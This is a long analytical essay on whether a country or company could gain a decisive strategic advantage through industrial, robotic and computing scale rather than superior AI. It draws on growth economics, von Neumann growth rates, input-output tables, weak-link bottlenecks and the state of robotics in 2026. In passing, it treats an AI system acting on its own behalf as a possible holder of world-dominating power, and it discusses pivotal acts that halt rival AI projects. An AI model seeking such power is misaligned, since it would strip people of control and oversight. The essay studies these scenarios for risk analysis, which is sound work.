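# Decisive Strategic Advantage from Industrial and Computing Scale Without Superintelligence

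## What would it mean to win by scale and not by intelligence?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals big enough to let its holder take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), defining it as "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". The holder could be a state, an alliance, a company or an AI system acting on its own behalf. Most writing on the subject assumes that one project gains the lead through intelligence, by building an AI smarter than everyone else's that invents weapons or strategies nobody can counter.

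A country or company might also win by quantity. Suppose that AI stops getting smarter, or that all the serious competitors have systems of about the same ability, and that one of them pulls far ahead in robots, chips, electricity and factory output. Its rivals' machines can design anything that its own can, but it has many more machines and can build aircraft, missiles and data centres faster than anyone else. Could it then make the others stop their AI programmes, by force or by pressure, and how many years would it need?

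### How much advantage is decisive?

World domination is a high threshold that changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from present and future attack. A country that could destroy its enemies but not stop them from destroying it in return would not meet that requirement. The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, coined the term "major strategic advantage" for a lower threshold, which is enough power to put human society at risk of a catastrophe, meaning ten million deaths or more.

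Stopping other people's AI programmes probably lies somewhere between the two. Under Pimpale's working definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an actor has the advantage if it could, on its own, prevent everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continued developing. Pimpale argues that an actor who can do this permanently will come to dominate with or without a war. The definition also includes "plausible political will", on the ground that a weapon no government would ever use gives it no advantage. Bostrom kept ability and willingness separate, which seems better because a government with overwhelming arms might refuse to use them for ten years and then change its mind.

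### Better minds or more machines

How far an actor must pull ahead depends heavily on its starting size. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. A small team therefore seems to have no hope of winning by scale without first making an enormous leap in ability.

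A large country needs much less relative growth to match the rest of the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the United States at about a quarter of world output. A country of that size would equal all the others combined if its output tripled relative to theirs. Forethought treats this as a peaceful route to a decisive advantage, since it requires no attack on anyone, and deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop it.

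Scale can also make an aggressor less dependent on the people or places it attacks. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, observed that a destructive plan is of little use to an attacker who cannot rebuild afterwards. An AI that depends on power stations run by people would lose its power if it killed them, and a country that buys its chips from the region it means to fight over could lose its supply. An actor with its own automated mines, power plants and chip factories would be free of that restraint, whatever the quality of its AI.

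Winning by scale overlaps with winning by intelligence, because Bostrom counted some kinds of quantity as superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and adding more of them improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice at any speed. A billion copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer would be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Winning "without superintelligence" therefore means winning without the quality kind, and the leader's advantage in scale includes having more copies.

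### What a plateau could mean

The simplest kind of plateau is a ceiling on the quality of AI reasoning that no developer gets past, because training runs have used up the available power, chips or data, or because researchers have run out of better algorithms. Latecomers eventually reach the ceiling too. After that, competitors differ in how many copies they can run and in what resources those copies can use.

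Rivals could also have equally capable AI even if there is no limit on AI capability. Two programmes might improve at the same pace for years if they copy, hire from and spy on each other well enough. This parity is more fragile than parity set by a limit, because one breakthrough kept secret would end it, and a lead in factories might then matter little.

AI quality may also keep rising, and unevenly, but have little effect on who wins. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect very fast progress from AI but accept that extra reasoning becomes less and less useful if laboratories, experiments and machines do not grow along with it. If that effect is strong, a country with far more industry could beat one with slightly better AI.

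These situations depend on different assumptions. A common ceiling is the cleanest test of scale because it removes intelligence from the comparison. Parity does so only while it lasts. If quality merely matters little, someone has to show how little, using evidence about weapons and factories rather than a definition.

All three are assumptions. AI was still improving quickly in late 2026, and by then AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to think the ceiling is high. The feedback loop in which AI does research that improves AI software must level off eventually, but they put the upper limit well beyond the human brain. They estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, measured by the computation a brain has used by adulthood. They also expect the largest training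 runs to reach power limits after growing about another 10,000-fold, probably within a decade. That could slow progress, but it is weak evidence that progress would stop, since better algorithms don't need a bigger power supply. Studying a plateau is still useful because it isolates the effect of scale. If scale alone could be decisive, avoiding or postponing superintelligence would not be enough to avoid the danger of one actor dominating the rest.

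### Why invention would go on

Technology can keep advancing even if intelligence stops increasing. Human brains have hardly changed in the past few centuries, yet people went from sailing ships to satellites. AI researchers of fixed ability would also keep making discoveries, and their number could grow much faster than the number of human scientists ever has.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put figures on this with a standard model from growth economics:

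growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below one because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The term with β accounts for each advance being harder than the last, since people find the easy ideas first. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, values based on economists' estimates for the period since 1930, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce as much progress as a century would at today's pace.

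Their conservative scenario comes close to a plateau. Training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and AI research does not set off an accelerating loop of software improvements. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the computing power for running AI doubles each year. Research effort therefore grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which in the model yields more than three hundred years of progress. If developers use every efficiency gain to run more copies rather than smarter ones, the ability of each copy does not rise.

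Under a stricter plateau, algorithms would stop improving too, and growth would come only from adding chips. Doubling the number of chips every year gives about a thousandfold increase in ten years. That is roughly enough for a "century in a decade" in the simple model, but MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their much more pessimistic formula, technology grows only with the logarithm of research effort. A thousandfold increase would then improve technology by about 9 per cent a year, against 1.5 per cent today. So a hard plateau might prevent a "century in a decade", but even under pessimistic assumptions technology would improve several times faster than it does now.

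Some people doubt that more researchers produce more discoveries. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so total output hardly depended on the number of scientists. In this view, the bottleneck is science's capacity to notice and spread results. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replied that the simple experiments had been done early on and each later one was much harder than the last. The physicist also doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep its present pace. This is a good reply, and β in the model already represents the growing difficulty it describes. The exchange still points to a weakness in the argument for scale. If λ were close to zero, a billion extra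 AI researchers would add almost nothing, and an advantage in scale would provide more of the same weapons but not better ones.

If λ is anywhere near the economists' figure, a lead in scale becomes a technological lead. The side with more chips can run more AI researchers, and after some years its weapons may differ from its rival's in kind as well as in number, even though neither side has smarter minds than the other.

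### Why stop a rival whose AI is no better?

Preventive action means steps to stop a rival's programme before it becomes a threat, ranging from refusing to sell chips to bombing data centres. AI safety researchers have a related idea, the pivotal act. Pimpale credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who used it for the single unilateral step of using a safe AI to halt all competing and possibly unsafe projects. A reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines it more broadly as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes on that scale as well, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for good events that "upset the current gameboard" and settle a win or make one far more likely.

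Sabotaging one competitor's data centre would be preventive, but it would be pivotal only if it permanently ended the danger from everybody's data centres. The word "positive" matters too, because the actor has to be right about which AI is dangerous, and an actor bent on conquest would describe its own attack in the same terms. The turn to safety also doesn't have to come from one dramatic act. *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues against that idea and in favour of many smaller acts by many people and institutions, which are harder to coordinate but involve less extreme risk. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines an intermediate case in which a leading project could take over the world but instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

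One reason an actor might go to such lengths after AI has stopped improving is that it might start improving again. The LessWrong page compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards in which a few aces stand for superintelligences. The dealing goes on until an ace turns up or some card stops it, and a plateau is a long run of harmless cards that do neither. Besides the public-spirited reason to stop the research, an actor who leads in scale has a selfish one, because a rival with a tenth of the factories and a much better algorithm could make the lead worthless.

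A leader might also want to keep AI out of other hands to prevent misuse, even if it was sure that nothing smarter would ever come. AI at a plateau could still be dangerous. Sotala argues that a system doesn't have to be generally superior if it has "crucial capabilities", meaning that it is good enough at something like biological warfare, cyberattack or manipulation. Sotala adds that a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war using ordinary human intelligence.

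The leader may also just want to stay ahead. Forethought points out that a country far ahead on technology will stop growing when it reaches the limits of technology, and that others will then catch up unless it has already turned its temporary lead into something permanent, such as control of the solar system's energy and materials. On Earth, preventing rivals from building up at all would serve the same purpose. Outsiders would struggle to tell this motive from the other two, since all three would justify the same early steps.

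### How the idea moved from minds to factories

The idea that machines could put their owner ahead of everyone else is older than Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage." Pimpale traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines designing better machines, and to the novelist Vernor Vinge and then Yudkowsky, who popularized the idea from the 1990s on. In these accounts, the advantage comes from the machines' intelligence.

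In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) argued that a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence, would be sufficient but not necessary for a decisive advantage. An AI would need only some offensive ability that exceeds the world's defences, and a small edge in the right one might be enough. Sotala also described two routes that do not require greater intelligence. In a "hardware overhang", cheap computers are already plentiful when somebody finds the right algorithm, so thousands or millions of AIs can run at once. In the slower route, businesses automate one task after another to save money, until AI runs large parts of society. In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a head start could be decisive even if progress were gradual.

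Factories became central to the discussion in 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse described an "industrial explosion", in which robots replace the human labour that has always limited output and industry begins to build more of itself. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world followed in August. In February 2026, Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used a formal model to study when an economic lead becomes self-reinforcing. It found an intelligence explosion "sufficient but not necessary" for such a lead, nearly the words Sotala had used a decade earlier. However, the finding concerns economic dominance, which falls far short of disarming a rival, and the report separates the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so.

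The whole argument for winning by scale needs five claims to hold, each resting on the ones before it:

1. Machines can do nearly all the work of production, including the work of building more machines.
2. Output then grows fast enough, for long enough, to leave ordinary economies far behind.
3. Whoever starts first stays ahead, despite trade, copying, theft and the rival's own investment.
4. A lead in output becomes military superiority, even over a country with nuclear weapons.
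5. That superiority gives the leader some way of stopping rival programmes at a price it will pay, before the rival catches up or strikes first.

Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about a 17 per cent chance.

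## How fast could industry grow if machines replaced all its workers?

A country can put up a new factory in a year or two, but it needs about twenty years to raise the people who will work in it. Extra machines are therefore worth less and less. A building firm with one driver gains little from a second excavator. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces today, and most of the rest replaces equipment that has worn out, because nobody would be available to staff many more factories. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

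Long-run growth has come instead from making each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, put that improvement at about 2 per cent a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. They then ask what happens when machines can do everything that workers do. In the simplest case,

Y = A × K + B × L

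where Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the productivity of each. Output can now rise without any increase in L. If the economy reinvests everything, A is simply the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With A fixed, the stock of machines grows exponentially and the workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. If A rises as well, growth speeds up. The robots might double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the next.

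Fast growth in this model does not depend on new inventions, so a ceiling on the quality of AI reasoning would not prevent it, provided machines could still do the work. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. The machines' initial cost matters less, because if a robot that can do every job can be built at any cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying.

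Industry could grow quickly even if machines replaced people only in making capital goods, such as power plants and machine tools, and not in consumer services. Consumption would grow more slowly than the stock of machines. In one version of the model, if machines account for a third of the contribution to consumer goods and people for the rest, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines. But for someone who wants missiles and data centres, the stock of machines matters more than consumption.

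### How quickly machines can copy themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

Imagine an economy that makes only machines and steel, with no human workers. Making one machine a year takes one machine working full time and uses up half a unit of steel. Making one unit of steel a year takes half a machine. To make 100 machines a year, the economy needs 100 machines in its workshops and 50 units of steel, and the steelworks need another 25 machines to make the steel. So 125 machines produce 100 new ones each year:

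growth rate = 100 / 125 = 0.8 per year

If every new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock doubles in 0.69 / 0.8 years, or about ten and a half months. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the growth rate falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and doubling takes about a year.

Making one input harder to produce has less effect than one might guess. If a unit of steel took a whole machine instead of half of one, the economy would need 150 machines to make 100, and the growth rate would be 0.67. If each machine needed a robot operator that cost a tenth as much as the machine, the rate would be 0.73. Delays also slow growth, since a machine on a lorry produces nothing. If L is the delay in years between finishing a machine and putting it to work, the growth rate g satisfies

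g = 0.8 × e^(−gL)

A half-year delay reduces growth to 0.59 per year, and a full year's delay reduces it to 0.49. Even at the slower rate, the economy doubles in less than a year and a half.

Growth would stop only if the economy needed something that it could not expand, replace or use more sparingly. Trammell and Korinek treat land and natural resources as a fixed input that receives a constant share of income, and note that this share is now below 5 per cent. At a 5 per cent share, a thousandfold increase in machines would lower output per machine by only about 30 per cent. In the very long run, growth in this model settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so it would fall to zero if technology stood still. That slowdown seems too distant to affect a contest lasting ten or twenty years. A resource with no good substitute would limit growth much sooner.

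A real economy makes thousands of goods, but the calculation has the same form:

x = Ux + Wx + gCx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ux is what the industries use up in production, Wx replaces what wears out, and Cx is the stock of buildings and equipment they need. Output that isn't used up or needed for replacements becomes new capital, which lets all the industries grow at the rate g. Only one mix of industries allows the highest g, and a computer can find it from the data.

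### What the American data give

Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made this calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026. The calculation relies mainly on the government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The latest detailed tables cover 2017. Binder combined them with figures on each industry's buildings and equipment, how fast these wear out and how many hours the plants run. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

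The calculation replaces every worker with robots and computing power but leaves production methods as they were in 2017. A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case. It works almost around the clock, doing about $260,000 worth of labour a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The thinking takes place in data centres. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. It can replace more than a hundred workers if a thousand trillion calculations a second are enough to match a human brain.

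The table gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| How hard the plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at central cost | Ten times that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
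| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows. Robots can change tools and make repairs faster than people, but equipment still has to cool down and cutting tools still wear out. The rate for wartime working hours, 0.79 a year, is a reasonable central figure. At that rate the economy would double in ten and a half months.

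At the central cost estimate, robots and computing have little effect on growth because they are a small share of what the economy has to build. Robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not affect growth significantly. This seems inconsistent with the table, where such a rise cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. After ten years at these rates, the economy with lower costs would be about 27 times larger than the one with higher costs.

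Computing costs could also be more than ten times the central estimate, because estimates of the computation needed to match a brain span four orders of magnitude. A high price for AI labour would normally not last long, since the cost of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. But under a strict plateau, where algorithms stop improving, only cheaper chips could lower the price. An AI that can do every job but needs a thousand times more computing than expected might produce no industrial explosion for many years.

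Construction time slows growth less than computing costs might. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. Builders use materials gradually, so the average delay between using them and opening the factory is roughly half the building time. An average delay of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lowers the central growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 a year. With two years for buildings and six months for equipment, it falls to 0.46. Binder's combined estimate is 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years. It assumes delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and also allows for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels.

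### How much people choose to reinvest

The calculation so far assumes that the economy puts all its output back into growth, which no society would do. Binder uses a standard economic model of saving, in which people prefer to consume sooner and don't want to live poorly now to be extremely rich in a few years. The growth rate then drops from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, and doubling takes 2.2 years. Choices about saving can slow growth about as much as a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing.

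A model of household saving may not suit an arms race. Binder points out that countries and companies compete, and that when returns are this high, those that consume less soon outgrow those that consume more. Ordinary demand for goods would last for at least three doublings of physical output, because bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times what is produced today. After that, governments that fear one another could still find uses for more factories, power plants and weapons.

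A coarser calculation for 18 developed countries gives rates similar to the American ones, so the result does not seem to be peculiar to American industry. Reliable data at the same level of detail are not available for China, which is a large gap. Chinese factories probably use more labour and less equipment for the same output, in which case they could copy themselves somewhat faster once robots supplied the labour.

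These figures are more trustworthy than most forecasts about advanced AI because they come from records of how factories actually make things. But the tables can hide a product that is far harder to expand than the rest of its industry, such as the most advanced chips. The figures also assume that robots can do every job in the 2017 recipes, which is untested because nobody has ever run an economy without workers.

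### Production methods designed for robots

Binder thinks the true maximum is higher, since American production methods suit human workers who earn human wages. An automated mine doesn't need a canteen, a payroll office or cabs on its trucks. Removing everything that exists only for workers raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year, if robots also put up buildings at the fastest speeds builders have achieved.

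Other changes come from different prices. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor purchase in an economy that doubles every year. Total output would grow about a billionfold over those thirty years, so the machine's contribution would be negligible for most of its life. Cheap machines that wear out quickly would make more sense. Cheap robot labour would also favour using more workers and less equipment. Together with better plant management, these changes raise the growth rate to about 1.3 a year.

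Some suitable methods have been used before. For decades, American companies bought more machinery to save on labour, and the growth rate the economy could have reached with free labour more than halved between 1947 and 2017. A 1947 steelworks needed many more people per ton than a modern one but less capital, so it could be the better investment if robots staffed it. If the economy can choose the best methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for the 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare, and also makes the other savings except the extra switch to labour, the growth rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8.

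With existing or historical technology, the central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. The savings on offices and canteens are the most convincing part of this estimate. The historical comparison is weaker for complicated goods, because it has to match 1987 machinery with 2017 machinery by inflation-adjusted price. The range also assumes full reinvestment and includes no new calculation of how quickly such an economy would exhaust cheap ores and fuels. A doubling time of one to two years is a safer assumption for judging how soon one country could overpower another.

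### Starting from today's economy

An economy can double that fast only if it consists mostly of building sites, machine shops and metalworks. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from 1.1 per cent of American output today to about 17 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. A country that fully automated tomorrow would still have an economy full of restaurants, hospitals and shops, with too few machines for making other machines to grow that fast.

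A simple formula gives a first idea of how long the change would take. Suppose investors put a share s of national output, Y, into a fully automated sector each year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital, K, grows according to

dK/dt = gK + sY

where g is the von Neumann growth rate. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the original economy, which we can treat as constant in size. If it takes k years' worth of output in capital to produce Y, the sector must reach K = kY. Solving for the time gives

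t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

About 13 per cent of American output now goes into buildings, equipment and housing, so s cannot be much higher than 0.13 at the start. With s at 0.13, g at 0.6 and k at 3, doubling takes 4.5 years. If investors put in only 1 per cent of output, it takes 8.7 years, and with 0.1 per cent it takes 12.5. The doubling time less than triples when investment falls more than a hundredfold, because the automated sector soon grows mainly from its own output.

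This matters if the leader is a company, because the largest technology companies can afford to spend a tenth of a per cent of American output, roughly $30 billion a year. In theory, one of them could build an automated sector as large as the American economy in twelve or thirteen years. That assumes it could keep buying land, ore and machine tools throughout, and that no government taxed away most of its profits or seized its factories.

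Binder also modelled the change with 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it already has and by what the others need from it. Living standards cannot fall in the model. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, because it starts out so small compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, because they are already large and power stations take a lot of capital. Everything else needs power, so utilities are probably the best single measure of how big the economy has become.

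If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. If it saves 30 per cent and the delay is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 per cent hardly speeds growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down surplus buildings for their parts doesn't speed it much, since most buildings are homes or in use. The number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth if factories ran around the clock.

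The slow start greatly reduces growth over ten years. An economy that doubled every year from the first day would be about a thousand times larger after a decade. If the first doubling took 4.3 years, the second 2.3 years, and each later one 20 months (Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output), it would be about sixteen times larger. That growth would still be unprecedented, but rivals would have several years before the leader became much bigger. This period would be shorter if companies had already built many robots and machine tools by the time of full automation, and longer if investors hesitated.

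Output could also rise before robots are plentiful. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI directing human workers could first increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In their account, fully autonomous robot factories come next, with an initial doubling time of about a year, close to Binder's result.

The yearly doubling has firmer support than the tenfold gain. For a tenfold gain with the same number of workers, each would have to produce ten times as much, using much more equipment or much better methods. In Binder's model, where methods don't change, doubling the electricity supply alone takes about four years. A tenfold gain in a few years would therefore depend on AI greatly improving how factories operate. AI could still do this if its abilities plateaued, since researchers of fixed ability can keep improving methods, but input-output tables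 can't show whether it would.

### Would a few human tasks hold everything back?

All these results assume that machines can do every task that production needs. Many economists think the last few tasks to be automated will limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". A car factory with unlimited engines and no tyres cannot sell any cars. Similarly, unlimited output on most tasks doesn't help much if people still have to do the others slowly.

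How much it helps depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, tasks can't make up for each other at all. At one or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share a of total costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − a))^(σ / (1 − σ))

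Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely good automatic programming would raise output by about 2 per cent. Automating all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise output by half. If 95 per cent of tasks were automated perfectly, output would be 20 times higher. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5 per cent, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a per cent a year.

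The 95 per cent figure is very sensitive to σ. The gain is less than threefold when σ is 0.25 and 8,000-fold when it is 0.75. Nobody knows the right value for an almost fully automated economy, because all the evidence comes from economies where people still do much of the work.

Binder replies that workers can switch to the tasks that still need people. If humans must still do one task in 20, the workers who lose the other 19 tasks can all do that one, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives the same number, but it keeps the amount of human work on the remaining tasks constant and relies on some substitution between tasks. Binder's argument works even if no such substitution is possible, as long as workers can switch.

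This reply works when the remainder is small. If the remaining tasks take up a share h of all human work today, output can grow by a factor of 1/h before labour runs short. With h at 5 per cent, the limit is twentyfold, which the economy would reach after about ten and a half years on the timetable above. With h at 20 per cent, the limit is fivefold, and a leader would grow for about seven years and then more or less stop. The need for retraining would bring the limit closer, since a redundant accountant would need time to become an industrial electrician.

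Binder adds that by the time the economy has grown 20-fold, someone will probably have worked out how to automate the final tasks. That seems likely if AI keeps improving but much less certain if it plateaus, because the last tasks could be exactly the ones that need smarter AI. Better robot hands or more training data might still solve them, but rapid AI progress would no longer be a reason for confidence.

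Which tasks remain also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples include comforting an elderly patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a business deal, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Most of these are services for people, and none is needed to make steel or robots. They would limit national income, which includes haircuts and nursing, much more than they would limit physical output. Trammell and Korinek make the same distinction between capital goods and consumption.

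The electrician is the worrying example because construction would be the largest part of the fastest-growing economy, at almost 20 per cent of output, and building sites are untidy and varied. Wiring a new factory designed for robots is easier than rewiring an old house. Still, if robots were bad at a fifth of construction work, the shortage would directly affect the process by which machines build more machines.

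### Why many economists expect slow growth

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are far below Binder's. In their simulation, automation makes output only 4 per cent higher in 2040, and 19 per cent higher in 2060, than it would be if growth continued at the usual rate. They run one version in which machines eventually do everything, one in which people always do a few tasks, and one in between. The three versions give almost identical results for 75 years.

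The reason is that automation arrives slowly in all of them. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the past, in which the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They got these shares by asking ChatGPT, and they warn that this is the weakest part of the work and that the numbers are likely to change. They have already revised one important number, the gap between the productivity growth of machines and that of people, from at least 5 percentage points a year in the January 2026 version to at least 3 in March. The January forecasts may therefore no longer hold.

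Growth becomes explosive in the version of their model where machines take over every task, which is consistent with Binder's model. The disagreement is about when that could happen. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the vast majority of weak links must be automated before growth speeds up much, which delays the large gains. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take these bottlenecks.

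Assuming faster automation narrows the gap between the forecasts but does not close it. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique written after a talk by Jones, reports that growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario. The critic expects at least 30 per cent by then, because automation could come sooner than Jones considers. An economy doubles in under six years at 13 per cent growth, and in about two and a half at 30 per cent.

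Some well-known estimates are smaller still. Jones and Tonetti report that the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points. Researchers at RAND compared an economy that adopts AI agents with one that uses AI only as a tool, and found that agents add an average of 3.8 points a year between 2025 and 2045.

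Binder objects that a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate, that AI will add about 1 per cent to American output over a decade, essentially assumes AI keeps its 2023 abilities. That would be a poor assumption for forecasting the 2030s, but it is useful for showing what happens if AI plateaus too early. The economy gains a few per cent if AI stops improving when it can help with some office work, but it can double every year or two if AI first becomes able to do everything a factory, a mine and a building site need. Whether scale could be decisive therefore depends first on whether AI can do all that industrial work before it plateaus.

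Even if it falls on the right side, companies have to adopt the technology and governments have to allow it. Binder argues that slow adoption would only postpone the explosion, and that regulation is unlikely to stop it everywhere because any country that permitted the robots would become vastly richer. But a delay of a few years matters a great deal in a race. If one country hesitated for three years while its rival's output doubled annually, the rival would grow eightfold in that time.

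Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder, thinks the series shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the tables are good evidence that steel, power and construction could expand this quickly without workers, but they contain no information about whether AI will be able to replace those workers.

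## What limits the supply of robots, chips and electricity, and who holds them now?

Robots in late 2026 can do a few warehouse and factory jobs reliably. They do many others slowly or with frequent mistakes, and can barely do most construction work. An industrial explosion would need robots that can do nearly all of this work, chips to control them, and electricity for both. American companies own most of the computing power for AI, while Chinese companies make most of the robots.

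### What robots can do today

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots, which turns camera images and written or spoken instructions into movements. Humanoid robots used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to move metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, they succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts they made or how fast they worked. If the 96 per cent applies to each bracket and a robot picks one every thirty seconds, it makes a mistake about every twelve minutes. A person nearby can easily correct the mistake, but a factory without workers would need another machine to do it.

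DeepMind's laboratory tests show that robots are improving quickly but still fail often at some tasks. The company's new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, whereas its predecessor always failed, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). It took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75 per cent of attempts, up from 29 per cent, and used a brush and dustpan successfully in 52 per cent, up from zero.

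*Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's (2026) review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes what robots could do without human control in February 2026. Picking up varied goods in a warehouse was the clearest success. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems were more than 99 per cent reliable, and Amazon's Vulcan arm worked at close to human speed. But no robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a computer case, and the best furniture-building robot held planks in position while a person drove in the screws.

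Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work twenty hours a day, so Rivière and Denain were more concerned about transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. Engineers can arrange a factory around its robots but not a building site, so weak transfer is most serious in construction, the industry an industrial explosion would need most.

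Transfer has improved since that review. The robot maker Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56 per cent of trials at tidying rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Better data therefore made a large difference, and companies could keep collecting it even if AI reasoning stopped improving.

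Some skills have also turned out to be easier for robots than experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult manual tasks says he had thought robots would need a sense of force to turn a key or spread peanut butter. Robots from Physical Intelligence learned to do both using only cameras, after people demonstrated the tasks by remote control. However, their success rate across the whole set was only about 52 per cent, and the robot turning the key was about five times slower than a person.

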